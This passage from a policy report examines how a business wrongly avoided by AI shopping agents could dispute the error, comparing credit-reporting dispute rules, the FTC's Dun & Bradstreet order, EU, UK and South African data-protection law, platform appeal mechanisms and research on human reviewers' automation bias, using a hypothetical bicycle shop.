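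ProPublica links the falling rates to this retreat. The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate and come from firms that charge customers to challenge accurate information, and the CFPB says AI agents are adding to the volume of complaints. Three companies are too few to establish the cause. But all three are subject to the same statute, so a legal duty to investigate doesn't guarantee similar results.

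### Repeating what the furnisher says

Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, lost about 85 points from her credit score because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She sent the credit bureaus documents showing this, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible. ProPublica reports that after she complained to the CFPB, all three bureaus replied, without addressing her documents, that they had verified the debt as hers.

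A bureau can "verify" a debt by asking the lender whether its records still show it. If those records are wrong, the lender will confirm the incorrect debt. Checking them again can catch a typing error, but it can't show that the lender linked the loan to the wrong person.

Careful checking also takes time. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. If they had checked every item by hand, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the bureaus had sent some nearly identical replies to more than 1,000 complaints each. Between January 2024 and June 2025, Equifax was the only bureau that reported finding any furnisher errors when it first investigated the disputes behind these complaints.

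### The Dun & Bradstreet order

The closest precedent for Northgate comes from business credit. Dun & Bradstreet sells reports on hundreds of millions of organisations, and suppliers and lenders use these reports to decide whether to deal with an organisation. When the FTC acted against the company, it relied on its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices, because the credit reporting statute rarely protects businesses.

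The FTC's 2022 complaint, attached to the United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment and Other Relief* (2025), alleged that when a business disputed a late payment, Dun & Bradstreet asked the supplier who had reported it to recheck, but didn't pass on any new information. If the supplier never replied, Dun & Bradstreet deleted the item, then restored it when the supplier's next data file contained it. A business could therefore win its dispute and later find the same error back in its report.

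The FTC made its order final in April 2022 and issued a revised version in January 2026. Kuehn (2022) points out in *Lessons Learned from Dun & Bradstreet* that the dispute rules resemble those for consumers but have shorter deadlines. The table compares the statute with the FTC's *Decision and Order*.

| Step | Consumer's credit file | Dun & Bradstreet's file on a business |
|---|---|---|
| First duty | Delete the item or investigate, free of charge | The same |
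| Time to investigate | 30 days, plus up to 15 | 7 business days for a name, address or operating status, 14 for public records and payment history, and up to as long again in each case |
| If nobody can verify the item | Delete or amend it | Correct or delete payment history, with no such duty for public records |
| Return of a deleted item | Only if the furnisher certifies it | For payment history, only if the source confirms it |
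| Reporting the result | Within 5 business days, with a revised report | Within 5 business days, with free access to the revised information but not to scores |
| Telling earlier recipients | On request, those who got the report in the last six months, or two years for employers | On request, those who got deleted payment history in the 60 days before the dispute or later |

The order requires Dun & Bradstreet's investigations to address the specific points the business raises. The company must consider its own files, public information and whatever the business submits, so it can't just ask the supplier to look again. If it misses its deadlines for more than 10% of disputes in a month, it must report this to the FTC. The order will last until at least April 2042.

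Northgate's dispute would not fit the order well. A fine is public information, so Dun & Bradstreet would have 14 business days, even though a registration number can settle this dispute as quickly as one about a wrong address. Applying the order's exception for restoring deleted payment history to news reports would be dangerous, because the newspaper would truthfully confirm its report and A would then restore the claim about Northgate. A should restore the claim only if it gets new evidence that Northgate is the company that paid the fine.

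### What the 2025 case alleged

In September 2025 the Justice Department sued Dun & Bradstreet for breaking the 2022 order. The complaint contained three counts:

- Dun & Bradstreet gave customers the wrong list prices before renewing their subscriptions. At least 8,542 notices quoted too high a price, and 6,579 customers overpaid by about $1.2 million in total.
- It misled customers about its products, for example by implying that paid services were likely to improve their credit reports.
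- It failed to keep required recordings of sales calls. It lost or failed to keep 106,309 call recordings in about three months.

None of these counts alleged that Dun & Bradstreet broke the rules on disputes. The company settled, and the Justice Department's *Dun & Bradstreet to Pay $5.7M to Resolve Alleged Violations* lists a civil penalty of $2,063,000 and refunds of about $3.7 million, some of which the company had already paid.

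Correcting a business's data does little for the business if the correction never reaches its scores. The complaint also describes a computer fault that corrupted updates to payment data for about six months in 2022. By mid-August, every update to the affected database was failing. Dun & Bradstreet didn't notice until September because it had moved the resources that checked for errors to other work. The government included this in the misrepresentation count because the company had promised scores that included updated data.

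The sales methods matter more for AI agents. According to the FTC's 2022 complaint, Dun & Bradstreet routinely pitched CreditBuilder, a subscription that cost $899 to $1,999 a year, to businesses that called about errors in their reports. Subscribers could submit suppliers' names so that the company could add good payment history. But the 2025 complaint says the company accepted only 28% of such submissions in 2021 and 19% in 2023. In one call, a salesperson mentioned the free dispute service but said it didn't offer "an opportunity to truly impact your credit file", then recommended the paid one.

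In a letter about the original settlement, the CFPB (2022) warned of "troubling conflicts of interest" when a company sells both credit reports and related services. An operator that sells advertising has the same conflict. Suppose A offered Northgate promoted listings at $1,000 a month and these brought back all the lost orders. Northgate would gain by accepting, because A's mistake costs it $3,750 a month. A would then earn $12,000 a year from its own mistake. A should therefore handle disputes free of charge and not tell its sales staff which businesses are involved.

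### Northgate's dispute, step by step

A has to know who is speaking for Northgate, but it should not make this too hard to prove. When Sheppard sent a later dispute by certified mail, TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it didn't believe the letter came from her. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one national credit bureau returned more than 90% of these. Either that bureau received far more fraudulent complaints than its rivals, or it suspected fraud much more readily.

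How much proof of the sender's identity A needs depends on what the reply contains. A company registration is equally good evidence whoever sends it, because A can look it up. An admission needs more proof, because a rival could write in Northgate's name, "We paid the fine and have changed our ways," and A might take the claim against Northgate as confirmed. The owner can show that a reply is genuine by quoting the reference number from the notice and writing from the shop's own email address. If A still has doubts, it should call the shop and ask for better proof before rejecting the reply.

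Northgate should say in its reply exactly what it disputes. If it wrote "We are not the company in this report", A would know to check which company the report describes, whereas "This report is false" would lead A to investigate whether anyone paid a fine. Other businesses might say that an allegation is untrue, out of date or missing an important fact, and each claim needs different evidence.

While A investigates, its agent could either keep avoiding Northgate or stop. The credit statute doesn't require bureaus to hide an item during a dispute, which favours whoever made the claim. A's agent should stop avoiding a business during the investigation if the business's evidence would refute the claim and shoppers would lose little should that evidence prove false. Northgate meets both conditions. A shop that may be taking money without shipping anything doesn't meet both, so the agent should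 keep avoiding it, but A should investigate faster.

A should check the claim with the regulator that imposed the fine, since its decision is likely to identify the company more precisely than a news report. A can compare the two companies' registration numbers, addresses and owners. The number alone isn't enough, because a dishonest firm can close and register again under a similar name. If the companies shared an owner, A would have to ask whether Northgate had taken over the other firm's business. A should also send Northgate's evidence to the newspaper and ask which company its report was about.

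A should tell Northgate what it decided, which evidence it relied on and what it has changed. It should also keep a record that these two companies are unrelated, so that finding another copy of the old report doesn't restart the dispute. Getting every agent to act on that record is a separate technical problem.

The timeline below uses invented dates and treats each change as taking effect immediately. It spreads Northgate's loss through A evenly at $125 a day, although the real loss would probably be higher just before Christmas.

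| Date | What happens | Profit lost if A suspends the avoidance | Profit lost if A waits for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | A sends the notice | $0 | $0 |
| 3 December | Northgate replies, and A confirms who sent the reply | $250 | $250 |
| 4 December | A writes to the regulator and the newspaper | $250 | $375 |
| 9 December | The regulator identifies the fined company, and A finds no link to Northgate | $250 | $1,000 |
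| 10 December | A tells Northgate the result and alerts the model developer | $250 | $1,000 |
| 11 January 2027 | A repeats its tests, and the selection rate is back at 12% | $250 | $1,000 |

A finishes well before 14 December, when the seven business days that the Dun & Bradstreet order allows for identifying information would end. If A kept the avoidance in place and took the 45 days that the credit statute can allow, the investigation would run until 17 January and Northgate would lose $5,875.

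### Who has to prove what

Northgate can easily prove that it is a different company. It would be much harder to prove that it had never turned a customer away because of race, since no document could cover every conversation in the shop. If businesses had to disprove allegations, innocent ones could often be unable to do so. An operator that avoids a business because of an allegation should therefore have to support the allegation. The business should supply the facts that only it can easily provide, such as its registration or a record of a refund.

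How strong the support must be depends on the harm on each side. If $b$ is what the business loses on each order when the operator wrongly avoids it, and $h$ is the average harm to a shopper per order if the allegation is true, avoiding the business has the lower expected cost when the probability $q$ that the allegation is true satisfies

$$q > \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

Northgate loses $75 in profit on each order. If the allegation is that it takes $250 and sends nothing, the threshold is 75/325, or 23%, as it was for a block list. If the allegation is instead that it cheats one customer in ten out of a $250 refund, the average harm is $25 an order and the threshold rises to 75/100, or 75%.

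Under the formula, a more serious accusation needs less proof, whereas courts often require more because a false finding of fraud does such damage to the accused. The formula covers only whether to hold back orders while the facts are uncertain. A 30% chance of fraud may justify steering shoppers elsewhere for a week, but it can't justify telling them that the owner is a thief.

Some allegations remain uncertain even after a careful investigation. If a former mechanic writes privately that a shop sells stolen bicycles, the shop might produce invoices for the models the mechanic named, but it couldn't prove that it had never sold a stolen one. The consumer credit rules require a bureau to delete an item it can't verify. Applied here, the same rule would protect an innocent shop, but it would also help a dishonest one, because customers and former staff often have no documents, and some would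 be too afraid to answer an investigator.

The Dun & Bradstreet order suggests a compromise, since it requires the company to remove unverifiable payment history but not unverifiable public records. An operator could likewise keep a court judgment unless the business showed that it was wrong or concerned someone else, but discard an anonymous accusation that nobody would support. Several customers who gave order numbers and independently described the same fraud would count as support, even if none of them could prove it alone.

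A newspaper investigation may fall between these cases, because the editor may stand by the story without revealing its sources. If A can neither confirm nor refute such a story, its agent shouldn't silently drop the shop because of it. It could instead mention the story to shoppers who might lose money and show them the shop's reply.

### A reply beside the allegation

A right of reply is a weaker remedy than correction, because the allegation stays in place. Under consumer credit law, people who lose a dispute may reply by adding a statement to their file. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if the bureau helps them write it. Later reports that include the disputed item must mark the item as disputed and include the statement or a fair summary. The Dun & Bradstreet order gives businesses no similar right.

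US law can't easily extend this remedy to newspapers. A Florida law once required newspapers to give political candidates they had attacked free space to reply. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), after the *Miami Herald* refused to print replies from Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature whom its editorials had opposed. The Court reasoned that printing a reply costs money and takes up space, that editors might avoid controversy to escape the duty, and that the government may not override their choice of what to print. Northgate can therefore ask the *Harbour Gazette* to add a clarifying line but probably can't make it publish a reply. Courts haven't settled whether an operator could use the same argument to keep a reply out of its agent's answers.

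Businesses already answer their critics on review sites. In a 2017 paper in *Marketing Science*, Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas compared the same hotels' ratings on TripAdvisor, where many managers replied to reviews, and Expedia, where they rarely did. After hotels began replying, they received about 12% more reviews, and their ratings rose by 0.12 stars on average. Proserpio and Zervas suggest that unhappy guests became less willing to leave short, poorly supported complaints once they expected the manager to answer. But in a 2018 paper in the same journal, Judith Chevalier, Yaniv Dover and Dina Mayzlin found that replies encouraged negative reviews in particular, perhaps because guests thought the manager was listening.

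Neither paper measured whether readers believed a reply to a particular accusation. Replies might still influence agents by raising a business's ratings, since even an extra 0.1 stars clearly affected agents' choices in the experiments by Allouah and colleagues. That would help a shop with unfair reviews, but not Northgate, whose problem is a news report.

Agents may never read a reply. If Northgate posts one on its own website, an agent that drops the shop after reading the *Gazette* won't see it. A reply at the bottom of the newspaper's page might work better, but an agent that reads only the headline or a saved summary would still miss it. An agent that reads the reply may give the newspaper more weight than the shop. The shopping experiments can't settle this because they didn't test accusations or replies to them.

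A could find out by adding replies to its own tests. It would compare the selection rate when the agent sees the report alone, when a reply is on Northgate's website, and when the reply is attached to the report. A would need about 1,210 independent runs in each condition to detect a rise from 6% to 9%, which would recover half of Northgate's loss. Even with a reply that worked this well, Northgate would still be losing $1,875 a month through A, and everyone who read the reply would see its name beside an accusation of racism. A reply suits disputes that nobody can resolve, but Northgate has proof and should get a correction.

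## Human review under data protection law

Operator A could give Northgate's registration papers to the same model that confused the two firms, and the model might confuse them again. The owner would reasonably want a person to review the papers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives some people a right to human review.

### What the GDPR gives people

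Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects them about as seriously. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

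Other rights apply no matter how the company made its decision. Under Article 15, people can ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from. Under Article 16, the company must correct inaccurate data without undue delay. Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can also make the company stop using it while the company checks, whereas US credit bureaus may go on reporting a disputed item. The company normally has a month to answer a request, or up to three months if it is complex.

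Article 14 comes closest to a duty of notice. A company that gets someone's personal data from another source must tell that person, usually within a month. There is an exception where telling them would take disproportionate effort, and an operator whose agents read millions of web pages would surely rely on it. Relying on it would be harder to justify if the operator had put one identifiable trader on a block list.

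### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told OQ their score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau could say that it had decided nothing. The Court sent the case back to the German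 court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether national law allowed the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The ruling could matter for agents if, for example, A's software gives each shop a trust score and its agents nearly always drop shops that score badly. A could not easily escape Article 22 by pointing out that the parent approves the purchase, because a parent who approves a bicycle from another shop has not reconsidered Northgate. But if A keeps no score and its agent reads the news afresh for every request, Northgate loses $75 in profit from each of hundreds of separate decisions, and a court might find that none of them is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

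### What explanation a company owes

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found CK's finances too weak. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

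An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed far more, including CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also listed other scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but not to hand over its algorithm. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on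 balancing the right of access*. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes.

The letter that A could send Northgate already contains this kind of explanation. It compares the agent's choices with and without the report of the fine, which identifies the cause without revealing how the agent weighs its sources.

The right is much less useful if the company resists. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU's judgment. If A's agent kept avoiding Northgate while the shop waited that long for an explanation, the shop would lose about $240,000 in profit.

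### Why most businesses can't use these rights

The GDPR protects natural persons, meaning human beings. Its preamble excludes data about companies themselves, including their names and contact details. If Northgate is a company, it can't demand an explanation or a human reviewer under the GDPR.

A sole trader can rely on data protection law because the law does not separate the business from its owner. A false claim that the trader's shop paid a fine for discrimination is therefore still personal data about the owner.

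A company's owner also has rights over an allegation that names them. If an agent's note names Northgate's owner as the person who turned customers away, the owner can ask A for the note and have it corrected, which would help the shop too. The owner would find it harder to use Article 22, because the agent's decision was about the company and affected the owner only through lost sales. A company named after its owner may have a little more protection. In *Volker und Markus Schecke*, a 2010 case about farm subsidies, the CJEU held that a company could claim the fundamental right to data protection to the extent that its name identified a person.

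### Northgate as a sole trader

Suppose Northgate and operator A were both in Ireland and the owner ran the shop as a sole trader. The owner could ask A what data it held about them and learn of the allegation and its source. A would not have to reveal which shoppers' agents had saved the claim, because giving someone a copy of their data must not harm other people's rights. A would have to correct any false notes it held and, where practicable, tell the companies it had passed the claim to. But if the agent held no false note and instead misread an accurate news report each time, A would have no false record to correct.

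If Article 22 applied, A's agent could not lawfully decide by itself to avoid the shop, because A has no contract with the shop, the owner hasn't consented, and a law authorising the decision is unlikely. A would have to involve a person in the decision from the start, which would be unworkable for an agent that compares dozens of shops while a parent waits. A court would therefore have a strong reason to hold that leaving a shop off a list does not affect its owner seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The owner could also do little about an agent that a parent runs at home, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities.

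The UK has come closer to a workable rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and lets companies make significant decisions by software alone in many more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But the company must tell the person about each such decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. A decision counts as solely automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement in it.

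Although Parliament relaxed the rule to make automation easier, a British sole trader would have a clearer claim to human review than an Irish one. A British company would have no claim. The sole trader would still have to show that the loss was significant. Northgate's owner, who loses $3,750 a month in profit through A alone, could make a good case, but a trader who lost one order a year could not.

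### A law that covers companies

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) of 2013 covers companies as well as people. If Northgate were a company in Cape Town, it could use the Act against an operator based in South Africa, or against a foreign one that processed the data using equipment there.

Section 24 lets a company ask for the correction or deletion of information that is inaccurate, misleading or out of date. The operator must comply or give the company credible evidence for the information. If they can't agree, the company may have a note attached to the record to show that it asked for a correction. If the operator changes information that affects decisions about the company, it must, where practicable, tell everyone to whom it disclosed the original.

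This suits Northgate's case. A news report about a firm with a different registration number is not credible evidence against Northgate, so A would have to delete the claim. The word "misleading" also covers a note that "news reports link the name Northgate to a discrimination fine", which might be literally true but would still mislead an agent choosing a bicycle shop.

Section 71 restricts decisions that affect a company "to a substantial degree" and rest solely on automated profiling, for example of its reliability or conduct. An agent that decides whether Northgate discriminates is judging the shop's conduct, but it isn't profiling the shop if it only ranks bicycles by price. A court would have to decide whether losing a tenth of its sales affects a company substantially.

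The section allows such a decision in connection with a contract if the operator takes appropriate measures to protect the company. These must include a chance to respond and enough information about the underlying logic to do so, but they need not include a human reviewer. A could therefore let Northgate respond and have software consider the response.

The table shows what Northgate could claim under each law, assuming that the law reaches operator A.

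| Law | Northgate as a company | Northgate as a sole trader |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Nothing, unless the data identify the owner | Access and correction, and perhaps a ban on solely automated avoidance |
| UK law after the 2025 reform | Nothing, unless the data identify the owner | Access and correction, with notice and human review if the effect is significant |
| South Africa's POPIA | Access and correction, with limits on automated profiling if the effect is substantial | The same |

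### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, published the same month, which amends the EU's AI Act. Member states' representatives confirmed an agreement on the AI proposal in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

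Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that the Commission wants Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's April working note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and moved the point about contracts to the preamble.

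Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the European Parliament had received more than 1,000 amendments but had no position yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected it to adopt one in February, after which the two sides can negotiate.

The change on contracts would make little difference to a sole trader whom agents avoid, because the operator has no contract with the shop. A change to the right of access could matter more. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could resist requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). Northgate's owner might want A's records both to correct them and to sue A, and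 A could refuse because of the second purpose. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is better for the owner because it focuses on abusive intent, such as provoking a refusal to demand compensation.

### Would a human reviewer help?

Uber closed four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that no human had properly considered their cases. Turki reports that the court agreed in three of the cases. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome. A's complaints desk would fail the same way if its staff could see only the agent's summary of the fine, or could not change what the agent did next.

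Reviewers with enough information and authority may still defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced also fell, from 82% to about 46%.

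Suppose 100 businesses dispute an agent's conclusions and the agent is wrong about 40 of them. Reviewers as accurate as the least experienced radiologists would correct 8 of the 40 mistakes but wrongly overturn 12 of the 60 sound conclusions, raising the number of errors from 40 to 44. Reviewers as accurate as the most experienced radiologists would reduce it to about 32. These figures are only an illustration, because checking a company's records is not like reading a scan, but they show that adding a human reviewer can make the results worse.

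Other evidence is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A software fault had made the county's system display some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendations when the score was wrong. They also had information from the calls that the software did not use.

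Northgate's dispute is closer to the call screening, because the reviewer would have registration papers that the agent did not consider. Comparing two registration numbers takes no special skill, so a human would probably get this case right, but software that looked up the numbers could too, and more cheaply. Human judgement matters more when the evidence is incomplete, as with a former mechanic's accusation that a shop sells stolen bicycles. But a reviewer is also more likely to defer to the agent in such a case, because no document plainly contradicts it.

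### What a reviewer must see and be able to change

At a minimum, the reviewer should see the exact allegation, the full pages behind it and everything the business sent in reply. For Northgate, that means the registration papers and the whole *Harbour Gazette* report, including the other firm's name. The reviewer should also be able to ask for missing evidence, such as the regulator's decision, and have enough time to read it. TransUnion's staff would have had roughly 32 seconds per item in 2021, which would not be enough.

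Reviewers should record their own conclusion before they see the agent's, so that they can check its explanation for anything they missed without first assuming it is right. They should also see the test results with and without the report, since the agent's explanation may leave out what changed its choice.

A reviewer who decides in Northgate's favor must be able to stop the agent from avoiding the shop for all of A's users, without permission from the team that runs the agent. This includes taking the shop off a block list and having false notes amended or deleted. If the reviewer reversed only the decision about one parent's bicycle, Northgate would recover $75, but the next parent's agent would make the same mistake.

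A can test whether its reviewers just agree with the agent. It can add invented disputes to their caseload, some in which the agent is plainly wrong and some in which it is plainly right, and count how often the reviewers reach the correct answer. If they catch only one in five of the planted mistakes, A should change how they work before it tells businesses that a human has reviewed their case.

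## Appeals outside the company that runs the agent

Operator A's reviewers work for the company whose agent made the mistake. If they reject Northgate's evidence, its owner will want someone outside A to review it. EU and UK laws already offer outside appeals to some businesses that a marketplace removes or a search engine drops. Few of these laws apply to shopping agents, but they show how an appeal for agents could work and which businesses it might leave out.

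### Marketplaces and search engines in the EU

Since July 2020, the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation has protected businesses that reach consumers through marketplaces, app stores, booking sites and search engines. Suppose Northgate were an Irish shop that also sold through a marketplace, and the marketplace hid its bicycles because of the fine. Under Article 4, the marketplace would have to give Northgate its reasons by the time the restriction began. If it wanted to close Northgate's account, it would normally have to give its reasons 30 days in advance. According to the regulation's preamble, lowering a seller's ranking is also a restriction.

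Under Article 11, the marketplace must run a free complaints system. Sellers can use it for breaches of the regulation, technical faults and anything else the marketplace does that affects them. If a complaint fails, they can turn to mediation. Article 12 requires the marketplace to name at least two independent mediators in its terms and to pay a reasonable share of the cost. A mediator helps the two sides reach an agreement but can't impose one. Small platforms are exempt from both articles.

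A business has fewer rights against a search engine. The search engine must publish the main factors behind its rankings. If a third party's notification leads it to delist a website or change a ranking in a specific case, it must also let the business inspect that notification. For example, if a rival told a search engine that Northgate was the fined company and the search engine delisted the shop's website, Northgate could read the rival's message and see the mistake. But if the search engine's software had found the newspaper report by itself, there would be no notification to inspect.

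Regulators made little use of these rules until 2025. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes the two cases that changed this. In July 2025 France's consumer protection authority ordered Booking.com to make its terms comply with the regulation by 31 January 2026 or face daily penalties capped at €69.35 million in total. The problems included how the terms dealt with reasons for suspending accounts, the explanation of rankings and the sharing of mediation costs. Booking.com made 44 changes, which took effect two days before the deadline.

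In November 2025 Italy's communications regulator acted against Refurbed, a much smaller Austrian marketplace. Refurbed had not told sellers clearly how to complain, had not published the required yearly figures on complaints, and had been late to name its mediators. The regulator gave it 30 days to submit a plan, followed by 120 days to build a proper complaints system.

Both orders improved procedures for every hotel or seller on the platform without deciding whether the platform had treated a particular business wrongly. Northgate would need a decision of that kind.

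### The proposed repeal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend the GDPR. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission's reason was that the Digital Services Act had made parts of the regulation redundant. BDK Advokati reports that the Commission also noted that businesses had made few formal complaints.

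Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands object to full repeal of the P2B Regulation. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, an informal negotiating document, they accept that some of the rules overlap, but point out that complaints under the Digital Services Act cover only illegal content and alleged breaches of a platform's terms. A seller that disappeared from a marketplace because of a software fault could complain under the P2B Regulation but perhaps not under the Digital Services Act. Some of the four governments have also received a notable number of complaints about rankings and about platforms that favour their own products. This weakens the Commission's argument about low demand, although some of the complaints were tip-offs rather than formal complaints.

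The Commission's proposal would keep the duties to give reasons and handle complaints until the end of 2032. It does not list the rules on ranking and mediation among the articles to keep, so businesses would lose those first, along with the right to inspect a third party's notification.

The member states appear to want a more limited repeal. After a meeting on 27 May 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU kept a compromise under which some articles would remain and be reviewed every three years. EU leaders had called in March for agreement on the simplification laws before the end of 2026, but the Parliament will probably not adopt its position until February, so the negotiators are likely to miss that target. The P2B Regulation stays in force in the meantime.

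### Outside appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act provides a stronger outside appeal than the P2B Regulation's mediation. It applies to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which store their users' material and show it to the public. Under Article 20, a seller whose listing a marketplace has removed or demoted has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the marketplace can't leave it entirely to software.

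If the seller is still dissatisfied, Article 21 lets it take the dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. The body must be independent of both sides and normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The seller pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the seller wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the seller's reasonable expenses. If the seller loses, it doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless it acted in obvious bad faith.

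These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, initially charged the platform €95 and the user €5, and refunded the €5 to users who won. By September 2025 it had issued more than 1,500 decisions and overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them.

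These rates don't measure how often platforms make mistakes. People who appeal are unusually confident in their case, and Appeals Centre Europe decided many disputes by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Most disputes were also about social media posts and accounts rather than shops.

The main weakness of these bodies is that their decisions don't bind the platform. The platform must deal with them in good faith, but a marketplace that lost to Northgate could lawfully go on hiding the shop's bicycles. Northgate would then have to go to court, where the body's decision might help it.

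Article 6(12) of the Digital Markets Act also requires the very largest companies, which the act calls gatekeepers, to offer businesses fair and non-discriminatory conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. Gatekeepers must publish a dispute settlement mechanism, which the preamble describes as independent and free for the business. Google Search has been subject to these rules since the Commission designated it in 2023.

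### The UK's Fair Ranking requirement

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for its conduct. The CMA imposed the Fair Ranking requirement on 17 June 2026, and Google has until 17 December to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The requirement will apply until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it.

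The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It protects every "publisher", meaning anyone who makes content available on the web, including a bicycle shop with a website. It covers unpaid results that Google shows to people in the UK, including those in AI Overviews (the summaries on its results page) and AI Mode (its conversational search). It does not cover advertising.

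Google must rank these results by objective criteria. It may not consider whether a shop advertises with Google, has another contract with it, has kept its pages out of Google's AI or has exercised legal rights against Google. A British Northgate could therefore enforce its rights without risking a lower ranking in return. Google must also judge its own products by the same criteria as rival products, but it is exempt for up to six months while it tests a new feature.

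If publishers can take specific steps in response to a change, Google must announce it at least 30 business days ahead. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives the example of Google's policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button. If publishers can't, but the change is significant and Google can explain it, the minimum is 15 business days. An example would be the introduction of BERT, a language model that helps Google interpret searches. Google doesn't have to announce everyday improvements or reveal anything that would help sites manipulate its results.

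A publisher's chance of an appeal depends on what Google did to it. The table shows the possibilities.

| What happens to the business | Complaint to Google | Appeal outside Google |
|---|---|---|
| Google's staff exclude its site from the search index | Google reconsiders, normally within 14 business days | Yes |
| Google's staff lower its ranking | Google reconsiders, normally within 14 business days | No |
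| A change to the ranking rules harms its market | Google accepts feedback and reports to the CMA if 50 publishers respond | No |
| An algorithm ranks it lower | No individual right | No |

The 14-day standard comes from the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, which are less strict than the notice itself. Google can take longer in exceptional cases, and can depart from the notes if it shows that it complies in another way. The CMA suggests that Google could provide the outside appeal by extending its mechanism under Article 6(12) of the EU's Digital Markets Act to the UK.

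The 50 publishers must respond within 30 business days of the end of a change's UK rollout. Google then has up to 15 business days to send the CMA the details. Sites owned by the same company count separately. If the CMA thinks the change may be harming a market, it will discuss remedies with Google, but it won't rule on individual publishers' cases.

The CMA first proposed that Google regularly summarise complaints and, if the complaints suggested a problem, publish a report on the effects of its own policy. Google replied that judging markets was the regulator's job and suggested a threshold of 50 complaints. The CMA agreed on both points. It also dropped its plan for an independent audit at the start. Google will instead report on its compliance every six months in the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is satisfied.

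### No appeal against an algorithm

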